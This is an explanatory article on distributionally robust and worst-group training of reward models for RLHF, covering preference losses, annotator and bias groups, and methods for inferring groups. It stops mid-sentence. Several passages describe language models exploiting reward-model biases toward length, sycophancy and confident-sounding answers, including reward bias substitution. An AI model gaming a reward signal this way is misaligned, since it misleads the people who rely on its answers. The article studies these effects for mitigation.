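# Worst-group and distributionally robust training of reward models

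## Reward models, groups and worst-case training

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a number rating how good the response is. Developers fit it to human choices between pairs of responses, then use its scores to train a chatbot or to pick the best of several answers. Ordinary training minimizes the average error over all the choices. A model can therefore have a low average error and still be wrong most of the time on a small part of the data, such as the choices of one population of annotators, the prompts on one subject, or the cases where people liked the shorter answer. Worst-group training gives that part more weight. It applies distributionally robust optimization (DRO), a framework from statistics and operations research for choosing a model that performs well under the least favorable of several possible data distributions.

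### Preference pairs and scores

Nobody can write a formula for tact or the right amount of detail, and writing ideal answers by hand is slow. Comparing two answers is much easier. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the standard pipeline. Developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on written demonstrations, collect comparisons of its outputs, fit a reward model to the comparisons, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

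The survey's running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The user preferred GPT-4's answer. The prompt, the two responses and the user's choice make up one preference pair. GPT-4's answer is more up to date, but it is also longer, at about thirty words compared with two, and the pair does not record which of these differences led to the user's choice.

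Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that happens to share the survey's title, gives the usual construction of a reward model. Take a language model, attach a small linear layer to its internal state at the last token of the response, and read off a single number $r(x, y)$ for prompt $x$ and response $y$. The link between these numbers and human choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ depend only on the difference between their scores:

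$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The margin, $m$, is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one. The recorded choice has a modeled probability of 50% at a margin of 0, 88% at a margin of 2 and 12% at a margin of −2. The reward model is trained to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss, $-\log \sigma(m)$. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 2.13 at a margin of −2. A pair therefore adds a lot to the loss if the model confidently misorders it, and almost nothing if the model orders it correctly by a wide margin.

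This formula depends only on the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the margins and the loss unchanged, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself.

### Average accuracy and the worst group

Average-loss training, also called empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the mean Bradley–Terry loss over all training pairs. Suppose the pairs are divided into groups by annotator, prompt domain or suspected bias. If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the data and has mean loss $L_g$, the average loss is $\sum_g p_g L_g$, so the loss of a group with 2% of the pairs gets 2% of the weight.

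A reward model gets a pair right when the margin is positive. Worst-group accuracy, in the definition that *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) gives, is the lowest accuracy the model reaches on any group. Suppose a test set has 1,000 pairs. In 900 of them people preferred the longer response, and the model gets 80% of these right. In the other 100 people preferred the shorter response, and the model gets 30% right. That makes 720 plus 30 correct answers, an average accuracy of 75% and a worst-group accuracy of 30%. Two other imaginary models show how badly the average can mislead on the same test set:

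| Model | Longer preferred (900 pairs) | Shorter preferred (100 pairs) | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model above | 80% | 30% | 75% | 30% |
| Always picks the longer response | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Equally good on both groups | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Ranked by average accuracy, the best of the three is a word counter.

Real preference data are less lopsided than this. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that the longer response wins 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the time in three datasets. But the low figure for the minority group is realistic. For *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 pairs in which humans preferred the shorter response, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. Five public reward models averaged 32.8% accuracy on these pairs, and the weakest scored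 20.3%, while guessing would have given 50%. Length and formatting favor the same response in this test set, so the result cannot separate the two biases.

### What optimization does to the errors

Developers use a reward model's scores as a target, so ranking 75% of test pairs correctly may not be enough. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses and the user receives the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Both methods select for high scores, including scores that are high by mistake.

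The size of the effect is easy to underestimate. RLHF normally includes a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the original language model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use the known solution to that problem:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Say a reward model gives padded responses an undeserved bonus of 0.5. Between two equally good responses, the bonus raises the predicted preference for the padded one from 50% to 62%, which would barely affect measured accuracy. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same bonus multiplies the odds of the padded response by $e^5$, or about 148.

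The mix of cases also changes. The survey by Liu and colleagues notes that the optimized language model produces responses that were rare or absent in the preference data, so accuracy on the old distribution guarantees little about accuracy on the new one. If the language model has drifted toward long answers, the reward model must repeatedly score long answers that a person would reject for a shorter one. Such cases made up only a tenth of the test set in the example. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reaches a related theoretical conclusion, that over-optimization arises mainly from errors among the highest-scoring responses, which optimization makes more common.

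Singhal and colleagues trained a language model against a reward model for WebGPT, a question-answering dataset, and its average output grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared only outputs of similar length, 2% of the gain in reward remained. On a dataset of technical questions, 53% remained, so length does not always account for nearly all of the gain. In the *BiasReducer* experiments, Liu and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B against one of their five reward models. Its answers grew from 274 to 331 words, while an AI judge's quality rating rose only from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10. After they corrected the reward model, the same training produced answers of 285 words with a rating of 4.53. With the correction, a second language model's answers were shorter but no better in quality. The correction edits the reward model's last layer after training, so these results are evidence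 about the harm that length bias does, but they don't show whether worst-group training would fix it.

### The robust objective

Average-loss training assumes that future data will look like the training data. DRO drops that assumption. The developer names a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of data distributions that might turn up, called the uncertainty set, and looks for the model whose loss is lowest under the worst of them. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write it as

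$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; z)\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $z$ for an example (here a preference pair) and $\ell$ for the loss. Everything depends on $\mathcal{Q}$. If it holds only the training distribution, the formula is average-loss training again. If it holds every distribution within some distance of the training data, the model may spend its effort on cases that will never occur, and Sagawa and colleagues warn that such models can be overly pessimistic. Some methods take a set of this broad sort and reweight individual pairs. Group DRO uses a narrower one, every possible mixture of the given groups.

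With that choice the problem becomes much simpler. A mixture assigns each group a weight $q_g$, with the weights nonnegative and adding up to 1, and its expected loss is $\sum_g q_g L_g$. This is a weighted average of the group losses. A weighted average can never exceed its largest member, and it equals the largest member when all the weight sits there. So

$$\max_{q} \sum_g q_g L_g = \max_g L_g$$

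and the search over infinitely many mixtures reduces to finding the group with the highest loss. In the example, suppose the mean loss is 0.45 on the pairs where people preferred the longer response and 1.10 on the others. If a share $q$ of future pairs belongs to the second group, the expected loss is $0.45 + 0.65q$, a straight line that peaks at $q = 1$. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the same reduction to preference data, with the Bradley–Terry loss on each group's pairs in place of $L_g$.

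The objective no longer includes the training shares $p_g$. This is often reasonable, because the shares can be accidents of how the data was collected. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) makes this point about medical data, where the sizes of patient groups reflect which tests doctors happened to order. In preference data, the shares reflect whom a company recruited and what those people chose to ask.

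Despite the reduction, training should still use all the groups, because the group with the highest loss depends on the current model. When that group's loss falls, another group can take its place, so a training algorithm has to keep adjusting the weights. A low worst-group loss also does not necessarily mean a high worst-group accuracy, because a few confident mistakes can give one group the highest loss even though another group has more pairs in the wrong order.

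### Three aims that share one formula

Researchers use this objective for at least three purposes, and success at one can be irrelevant to another.

Sagawa and colleagues mainly aim to protect models against spurious cues. One of their tasks is to decide whether one sentence contradicts, follows from or is neutral toward another. In the training data, words like "never" appear disproportionately in contradictions because of how crowdworkers wrote the sentences. A model trained to minimize average loss scored 82.5% overall but 65.7% on its worst combination of label and cue. Every example in this task has a right answer, so a model could in principle do well on all groups at once. The groups are only a way to penalize reliance on the cue. Length is a similar cue in preference data, but it is less clearly spurious, since a longer answer is sometimes better because it says more.

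This kind of scheme covers only the cues that someone has named. When Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from the reward during reinforcement learning, responses got shorter as intended, but the language model also began to express more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. They changed the reward directly and did not use group DRO, but a reward model trained with groups based on length alone could plausibly come to rely more on confidence in the same way.

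Serving annotator populations equally is a different problem, because people can disagree without anyone being mistaken. Suppose 90% of annotators belong to a population that prefers response A, and the other 10% prefer response B. A shared reward model has a single margin $m$ between A and B. Average-loss training moves it to $\sigma(m) = 0.9$, with a loss of 0.11 for the majority and 2.30 for the minority. Worst-group training moves it to $m = 0$, with a loss of 0.69 for everyone and no preference between the responses. More data will not resolve this disagreement. Ramesh and colleagues add a description of the group to the prompt, so that the same response can receive different scores for different populations, but this works only when the system knows whom it is serving. Otherwise, someone has to decide whether indifference is fairer than following the majority, because no training objective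 can settle that question.

Some gaps between populations have causes other than a conflict of values. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained reward models on many random subsets of a preference dataset called Community. The models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Those users did not differ from the others in English proficiency or the topics they raised. But almost all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment, so education may not be the cause.

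Group DRO is least useful for making a reward model robust to new prompts. If the groups are mathematics, physics and chemistry, the objective covers any future proportion of the three. It does not cover questions about law, or chemistry questions much harder than those in the training set. *TPO* (2026), a paper on preference training for unfamiliar data, explains that group DRO holds the distribution inside each group fixed, so it leaves out changes in the prompts and in what people prefer given a prompt. Good worst-group accuracy on the training subjects is therefore weak evidence of good accuracy on a new subject.

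The acronym GRPO has two meanings in this literature. Ramesh and colleagues apply the worst-group objective to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and they call their family of methods Group Robust Preference Optimization (GRPO). Far more papers, and Lambert's textbook, use GRPO for Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the "group" is a set of responses to one prompt, each scored relative to the others. This algorithm is unrelated to annotator groups or worst-case training. The version of the robust method that uses the DPO loss is called GR-DPO, which is less ambiguous.

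## Choosing the groups

Group DRO protects a reward model against changes in the proportions of the groups that the developer has defined. If the model's failures are spread evenly across those groups, reweighting the groups doesn't give the failures more influence, so a poor choice of groups can make group DRO useless. Developers mostly divide preference pairs by who made the choice, what the prompt is about, or whether a suspected bias favors the preferred response.

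### Groups of annotators

Grouping data by annotator population guards against a reward model that fits most annotators' tastes and misjudges the rest. It requires a record of who made each choice and some facts about that person, and most preference datasets have neither. Verhoeven and colleagues chose PRISM and Community for their experiments mainly because both include such records. PRISM lists each user's age, gender, ethnicity, location, education and employment, among other things.

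A stable identifier for each annotator is useful even without demographic information, because it allows a reward model to be tested on people who weren't in its training data. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on calibrating reward models to individual raters, used 26,876 PRISM pairs from 1,391 people and kept 278 of them out of training. If the pairs were split at random, the same person would appear in both the training and test sets, and the test would partly measure how well the model had learned that person's habits.

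Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, used PRISM to check whether public reward models serve some groups worse than others. PRISM's roughly 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, had rated responses from 21 language models. Li's team turned the ratings into pairwise choices and computed, for each group, the share of choices that a reward model ordered the same way as the participant. They tested nine reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and grouped participants by nine attributes. The table gives the gap between the best- and worst-served group, in percentage points, for five of the attributes.

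| Attribute | Smallest gap among the nine models | Largest gap | People in the smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 | 3 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 11.1 | 5 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 | 8 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 | 43 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 | 20 |

The attributes with the widest gaps, such as religion, also have the smallest groups. PRISM has three Sikh, five Hindu and six folk-religion participants, against 711 with no religion. When some of the ten groups are this small, the difference between the best and worst will tend to be large by luck alone. The evidence on location is firmer. Its gaps are narrower, but every group in the comparison has at least 43 people, and for eight of the nine models a chi-squared test gave a smaller p-value for location than for religion. The gender gap was under 3 points for seven of the nine models.

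Li and colleagues also propose a repair, Fair Reward Modeling (FaRM). They prompted language models such as GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of each population would, and then fine-tuned a reward model on pairs of these answers, $a^1$ and $a^2$, from different populations. The loss is

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r_\theta(x,a^1)-r_\theta(x,a^2))^2\big] + \lambda\,\lVert\theta-\theta^{(0)}\rVert^2$$

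The first term pushes the two scores together. The second keeps the parameters close to their original values $\theta^{(0)}$, because otherwise the model could reach zero loss by giving every response the same score.

On a 3-billion-parameter reward model, FaRM cut the average gap across the nine attributes from 5.5 to 3.1 points. The model's benchmark scores fell by 9.8 points on ordinary chat, 11.0 on difficult chat, 5.2 on safety and 8.4 on reasoning. On a 2-billion-parameter model, the gap fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points, and scores fell by 3.0 to 5.6 points in each category. Losing 5 to 11 benchmark points on the larger model seems a lot for a 2.4-point reduction in the gap, though Li and colleagues call the loss slight. The reduction may be overstated, since they tried several values of $\lambda$ and reported the model that did best on the test data.

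Unlike worst-group training, FaRM aims to narrow the gaps between groups, and a gap can narrow because the best-served group does worse. Li's team reports that the underserved groups improved while some well-served ones got worse. The method also relies on a language model to predict what, say, a Buddhist would answer, which may not match what Buddhists prefer.

Demographic labels are a rough guide to what people want. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, reports that gender, race, age and politics affect judgments on socially charged tasks such as spotting hate speech, but don't consistently explain disagreement on tasks like rating sentiment or word similarity. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) suggests that in some datasets individual taste matters more than group membership. Groups based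 on religion would probably do little to improve a reward model that scores code, but they could matter a good deal for one that scores answers about abortion.

### Groups of prompts

Prompt domains are the easiest groups to obtain. Many reward models are trained on mixtures of smaller datasets on mathematics, coding, safety or general conversation, so a pair's source dataset can often serve as its group label, and a classifier can label the rest. Grouping by domain guards against a change in what users ask about.

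Differences between domains can be much larger than those between populations. Before FaRM, the 2-billion-parameter model in Li and colleagues' experiment scored 94.4 on ordinary chat, 76.4 on reasoning, 49.9 on safety and 40.8 on difficult chat. The average, 65.4, describes none of these scores well. Some of the spread arises because some test categories are harder than others. But the 3-billion-parameter model scored 84.9 on difficult chat, which was also its lowest score, so difficulty alone does not explain the smaller model's low score there.

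Domains and populations overlap, because different people ask about different things. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, point out that existing fairness research on language models requires the same question for every group, which is often impractical. They used expert-written research texts to avoid this requirement and found statistically significant gaps between groups in every reward model they tested. But a gap between populations that ask different questions is hard to interpret. If one population asks more about medicine, and the reward model is weak on medicine, that population's accuracy will be low even if its preferences are typical. Comparing populations within each domain separates the effect of their topics from the effect of their preferences, provided there are enough pairs.

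### Aligned, conflicting and tied pairs

Grouping the data by an attribute that may bias the reward model, such as response length, guards against shortcuts like scoring the longer response higher regardless of its content. This requires no information about annotators, only a way to measure the attribute in each response.

The usual way to choose groups comes from classification, where each combination of a label and a spurious attribute forms a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) illustrates this with Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures. The label is waterbird or landbird and the background is water or land, which makes four groups. Most waterbirds appear against water, so a classifier can rely on the background and misclassify waterbirds that appear against land.

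Preference pairs have a symmetry that bird pictures lack. Let $z$ be 1 if the person preferred the first response and −1 if the person preferred the second. Let $a$ be 1 if the first response is longer, −1 if the second is longer, and 0 if they are about the same length. The recipe would make a group of each of the six combinations of $z$ and $a$. The Bradley–Terry loss on the pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(z\,[\,r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\,]\big)$$

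Now swap the two responses. The difference in brackets changes sign, and so do $z$ and $a$. The loss stays the same, because the two sign changes cancel, and for the same reason the product $za$ stays the same. The order of the responses is an accident of how someone stored the data, so the groups should depend only on $za$:

- $za = 1$: aligned pairs, in which the person preferred the longer response.
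- $za = -1$: conflicting pairs, in which the person preferred the shorter one.
- $za = 0$: tied pairs, on which a length bias has little effect.

Keeping all six groups has no benefit when the model scores each response separately. If the responses are in random order, the six groups are just three groups, each split randomly in half. If the dataset always lists the preferred response first, three of the six are empty. A model that reads both responses together may favor whichever comes first, and then the order matters.

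In ordinary classification, merging the groups like this is only an approximation, but it seems to be a good one. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained image and text classifiers with many groupings. Average accuracy on the worse of two test groups was 77.9% with the four attribute-by-label groups and 77.2% when these were merged into aligned and conflicting groups, compared with 70.5% for average-loss training.

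Groups based on length can be built by counting tokens. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, using test pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where people preferred the longer response 58% of the time. They compared standard reward models with corrected ones trained to make the score less correlated with a fitted curve of score against length.

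| Reward model | Aligned pairs | Conflicting pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% |
| Gemma2-9B, standard | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemma2-9B, corrected | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% |

The standard Gemma model scored below chance on the conflicting pairs. The correction is not group DRO, but with it the model got two-thirds of those pairs right with almost no loss in average accuracy, so the pairs were learnable. Balancing the training data by length, which is closer to group weighting, has had more mixed results. Singhal and colleagues found that few of their interventions reduced the correlation between length and score while keeping good accuracy, although balancing worked reasonably well on technical questions.

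The partition needs a threshold for treating two responses as equal in length. Zhao and colleagues found that scores rose steadily with length up to about 100 tokens and then leveled off, so an extra 30 tokens matters more in a short response than in a long one. A ratio, like the factor of 1.3 that Liu and colleagues used in *BiasReducer*, fits this pattern better than a fixed number of tokens.

Developers may also want to check whether the preferred responses in their data tend to be longer or shorter than the rejected ones. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) found that preferred responses tended to be longer in its Llama 3 dataset and shorter in its Phi-3 dataset. Group DRO gives the same result whichever group a developer calls aligned. But a simpler method that always adds weight to pairs with a shorter preferred response would strengthen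 the Phi-3 data's existing bias toward shorter responses.

### Two biases at once

Sycophancy, the tendency to favor responses that agree with the user, is harder to measure than length because a person or language model has to judge which of two responses is more agreeable, and will sometimes be wrong. Alloula and colleagues found that group DRO's performance dropped once more than 10% of the group labels were wrong, but stayed above that of average-loss training. However, they added the errors at random. A judge that mistakes politeness for sycophancy would make systematic errors, which could hurt performance more.

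With two biases, length and sycophancy, each pair is aligned, conflicting or tied on each bias, which makes $3 \times 3 = 9$ cells. Grouping by attribute and label would give $2 \times 3 \times 3 = 18$ cells, which the swap again merges two by two into the same 9. In general, $k$ biases make $3^k$ cells, so four biases make 81.

The cells can be very uneven. Take an imaginary dataset of 10,000 pairs, 52% of them aligned on length, 38% conflicting and 10% tied. Few users state an opinion, so 92% of the pairs are tied on sycophancy, with 5% aligned and 3% conflicting. If the two biases are independent, the counts are:

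| | Sycophancy aligned | Sycophancy conflicting | Sycophancy tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length aligned | 260 | 156 | 4,784 |
| Length conflicting | 190 | 114 | 3,496 |
| Length tied | 50 | 30 | 920 |

A model that relies on either bias should do worst where both point to the wrong response, and that cell has 114 pairs.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, added sycophancy to a dataset to test how much it would mislead a reward model. In each prompt the user suggested an answer to a question, and the preferred response was always the correct one. In the training data, they put "Yes, you are right." in front of the preferred response in 80% of the prompts where the user was right, and in front of the rejected response in 20% of the prompts where the user was wrong. If the two types of prompt are equally common, 40% of the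 pairs are aligned, 10% are conflicting and 50% are tied. They then varied these proportions in the test data and recorded each model's lowest accuracy.

In a second experiment they planted a concept bias, a reliance on the topic of a text. The task was to classify shoe reviews. In the training data, positive reviews were about color and negative ones about size. The test data weakened or reversed this link.

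| Reward model | Worst case, sycophancy | Worst case, concept |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47% | 31% |
| CRM, which penalizes dependence on the bias | 54% | 34% |
| CARD, their method, which scores a representation with the bias removed | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

These are the worst accuracies over mixtures of pairs, so accuracy on the conflicting pairs alone could be even lower. All the models were small networks on top of BERT, a language model from 2018, so the exact figures may not carry over to current reward models. The concept experiment also illustrates a limit of group DRO. Its training data contained no conflicting pairs, and reweighting a group has no effect when the group has no examples.

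### When the gap and the cause are different

Alloula and colleagues found that choosing groups by an attribute with a large accuracy gap can be worse than doing nothing. They based their setup on a real chest X-ray model that was less accurate for one sex. Rebalancing the data by sex had not helped. Later work traced the gap to chest drains and ECG wires, which the model had treated as signs of disease and which appeared at different rates in men and women.

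They recreated this in four datasets. In one population, 95% of the training examples followed a shortcut, and in the other 80% did. Weighting a population scales its examples that follow the shortcut and those that conflict with it equally, so no weighting of the two populations can bring the share that follows the shortcut below 80%. Weighting the two kinds of examples separately can bring it to 50%. Grouping by population reduced overall test performance in 10 of 16 experiments. Accuracy on the worse-served population averaged 69.4% with groups based on population, 70.5% with average-loss training, and 77.9% with groups based on the shortcut and the label.

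The same thing could plausibly happen with reward models, though this study covers only shortcuts in classifiers. If annotators in one region choose concise answers more often, a length bias will show up as a regional gap, and grouping by region will be a poor remedy. But if people in two regions want different things from a chatbot, grouping by region is sensible, and the developer has to decide how much each region should count.

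### Coarse and fine groups

A model can fail on part of a coarse group even when its average accuracy on the whole group is high. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) tested classifiers of toxic comments on data with labels for eight identities, such as male or Christian. Crossing each identity with the toxicity label gives 16 groups, and adding every pair of identities brings the total to 72. Every method had lower worst-group accuracy on the 72 groups than on the 16, including group DRO, which had trained on the 16. Some of this is arithmetic, because the 72 groups include the original 16, so the minimum over them cannot be higher.

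Dividing the data into finer groups leaves fewer examples in each. The *PEBS* dataset has about 19 pairs per person, so making each annotator a group would mean estimating each group's loss from about 19 examples. Sagawa and colleagues approximate a group's generalization gap as proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is its number of training examples. By that rule, the gap for the cell with 114 pairs would be about 6.5 times the gap for the cell with 4,784. A large model can lower its training loss on 114 pairs by memorizing them, without learning anything general about length or sycophancy.

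Alloula and colleagues found no significant harm from using finer groups, but they mostly tested splitting groups in two. Their result is some evidence that a developer can safely go from three groups to six, but very little evidence that using 81 is safe.

Overlapping groups are a useful compromise. Instead of nine cells, the developer can use three groups for length and three for sycophancy, assign every pair to one of each, and minimize the highest of the six losses. The smallest group in the imaginary dataset then has 300 pairs instead of 30, and four biases need 12 groups instead of 81. However, a failure confined to one combination, such as pairs that conflict on both biases, can again go unnoticed.

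### When one bias replaces another

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that it is hard to anticipate every way a language model might exploit a reward, so any list of biases is likely to be incomplete. Correcting a known bias can also make an unknown one worse, because optimization shifts toward other shortcuts that correlate with the one removed from the reward. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

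Their main evidence is an experiment in which they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. With the strongest penalty, responses averaged 170 tokens, compared with 204 without a penalty. The model's average stated confidence was also higher, at 0.84 rather than 0.80, but its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, was 41% rather than 56%. Reinforcement learning without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused both differences. One likely reason is that hedging takes extra words, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models already tend to favor confident answers.

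Group weights could cause a similar shift by changing the effective mix of training data. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict in which other readers found them at fault. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and the prompt. Suppose the same pattern holds in a set of 10,000 preference pairs, 6,000 of them aligned on length and 4,000 conflicting. In 800 pairs one response is more sycophantic, and people chose it exactly half the time, so sycophancy predicts nothing. But sycophantic responses tend to be shorter, so the pairs where people chose them are mostly in the length-conflicting group:

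| | People chose the sycophantic response | People chose the other response |
|---|---|---|
| Length aligned | 100 | 300 |
| Length conflicting | 300 | 100 |

If worst-group training raises the weight of the length-conflicting group from 40% to 70%, each of its pairs counts 1.75 times and each length-aligned pair counts half. The weighted totals are then 575 choices for the sycophantic response and 325 against. The sycophantic response now wins 64% of the time, so the correction for length pushes the reward model toward sycophancy.

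Alloula and colleagues describe the same effect in their classifiers. Balancing the groups for one attribute created a correlation between the label and a second attribute, and defining the groups by both attributes removed that correlation. Neither study tested group weights on a reward model, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses, such as test accuracy, can always distinguish a successful correction from a substitution, even with access to the true reward. The outcome also depends on what the language model being trained tends to write. None of the 30 published methods they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. They recommend optimizing at least two different language models against the corrected reward, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy in the outputs as well as correctness.

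### A procedure for choosing

A developer could choose groups in the following order.

1. Train an ordinary reward model and measure its accuracy on held-out pairs under every partition that the data allows. Hold out whole annotators where the data identifies them.
2. Look for the cause of each large gap. If annotators in one region get worse results, compare regions within the length-aligned pairs and again within the length-conflicting pairs. If the gap disappears, group by length. If it remains, region is a better candidate.
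3. Tabulate the suspected biases against each other. If the conflicting pairs for one bias are mostly aligned pairs for another, include both in the partition.
4. Count the pairs and the people in each group. Three annotators are still only three people, however many pairs they contributed. Merge groups that are too small or let them overlap, and collect new pairs for any that are empty.
5. If no available attribute seems related to the failures, do not invent groups. Random groups generally did worse than average-loss training in the experiments of Alloula and colleagues. The alternatives are to infer groups from the model's own errors or to use a pair-level robust loss.
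6. Keep some partitions for evaluation only. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) rescored its models under several combinations of attributes and several cut points, and their worst-group performance generally held up. An improvement that appears only under the partition used in training is a reason to go back to step 2.

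## Finding groups when labels are missing

Some group labels are easy to recover. A script can count the tokens in two responses and mark the pair as aligned or conflicting on length, even if nobody thought about length when collecting the data. An annotator's population is harder to recover, because a prompt and two responses don't reveal whether the person choosing was 19 or 70. Other biases leave evidence in the text, but nobody has thought to measure them, so the developer doesn't know what to count.

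Methods for finding hidden biases mostly start from a first model's mistakes, while those for finding hidden populations mostly start from people who make similar choices.

### Using a first model's mistakes

A model that has trained only briefly tends to pick up easy shortcuts, so the examples it gets wrong are disproportionately those where the shortcut fails. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, turned this into a procedure with two stages:

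1. Train an ordinary model for a limited number of steps. Collect the training examples it gets wrong, called the error set.
2. Train a second model on all the data, repeating each example in the error set several times.

For a reward model, the error set would be the training pairs with a negative margin. The first model's training has to stop early because a large model eventually fits every pair, which would leave the error set empty.

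Liu and Haghgoo's team tested this on four classification tasks. The table shows accuracy on the worst group, followed by that group's share of the training data and of the error set.

| Task | Average-loss training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO with true labels | Share of training data | Share of error set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 1.2% | 19.1% |
| Hair color in celebrity photos | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 0.9% | 9.4% |
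| Contradiction between sentences | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Toxic comments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 0.9% | 7.8% |

On average, the method closed 75% of the gap between average-loss training and group DRO, but it lowered average accuracy by 1.5 to 7.6 points. The gain was smallest on the contradiction task, where the error set was least concentrated.

Even on Waterbirds, four-fifths of the error set came from outside the worst group, but this seems not to matter much. When the researchers replaced each picture in the error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. So the method works mainly by changing group proportions, much as group weights do, and the particular examples it finds are not especially useful.

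I would expect a weaker effect on preference data, because reward models misorder many pairs for reasons unrelated to any shortcut.

 

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 pairs, 6,000 are aligned on length and 4,000 are conflicting. If a first model orders 80% of the aligned pairs and 57% of the conflicting ones correctly, the error set has 1,200 aligned and 1,720 conflicting pairs. Conflicting pairs make up 59% of the error set, compared with 40% of the data. Repeating the error set five times brings each group to about 10,800 pairs, but it also gives five times the weight to 1,200 aligned pairs that the model got wrong for some reason other than length.

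### Searching for the most revealing split

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, search for groups instead of using the error set. They train a reference model, freeze it, and divide the training examples into two groups so that the model's behavior differs between them as much as possible. A method such as group DRO then trains a new model on the two groups. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) reports that on Waterbirds the search put most of the birds on unusual backgrounds into the same group. Group DRO with the inferred groups reached 78.7% accuracy on the worst true group.

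For a reward model, a short calculation shows what such a search would find. One standard test of whether a model treats two groups alike is to multiply all its scores by a number $w$ and ask whether $w = 1$ is the best choice for both. A pair with margin $m$ has loss $-\log\sigma(wm)$, and the slope of this loss at $w = 1$ is

$$-m\,\sigma(-m)$$

The slope is −0.24 at a margin of 2 and 1.76 at a margin of −2. It is negative for every correctly ordered pair and positive for every misordered one, so the total slopes of the two groups are furthest apart when one group contains all the correctly ordered pairs and the other contains all the misordered pairs. If the search can assign each pair freely, it ends up with the error set from *Just Train Twice*.

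Both methods therefore need a first model that relies on the shortcut. Creager and colleagues found that environment inference failed in an experiment with colored digits, where color was the shortcut, when shape predicted the label better than color did. The reference model had learned shape, so its mistakes had little to do with color. Similarly, if a reward model already handles length well, its mistakes will not be concentrated in the length-conflicting pairs, and giving those mistakes more weight will not correct a length bias.

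### Inferring groups during reinforcement learning

Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, applied a similar idea one step later in the pipeline. They left the reward model alone and changed the reinforcement learning that follows it. Their method alternates between two updates:

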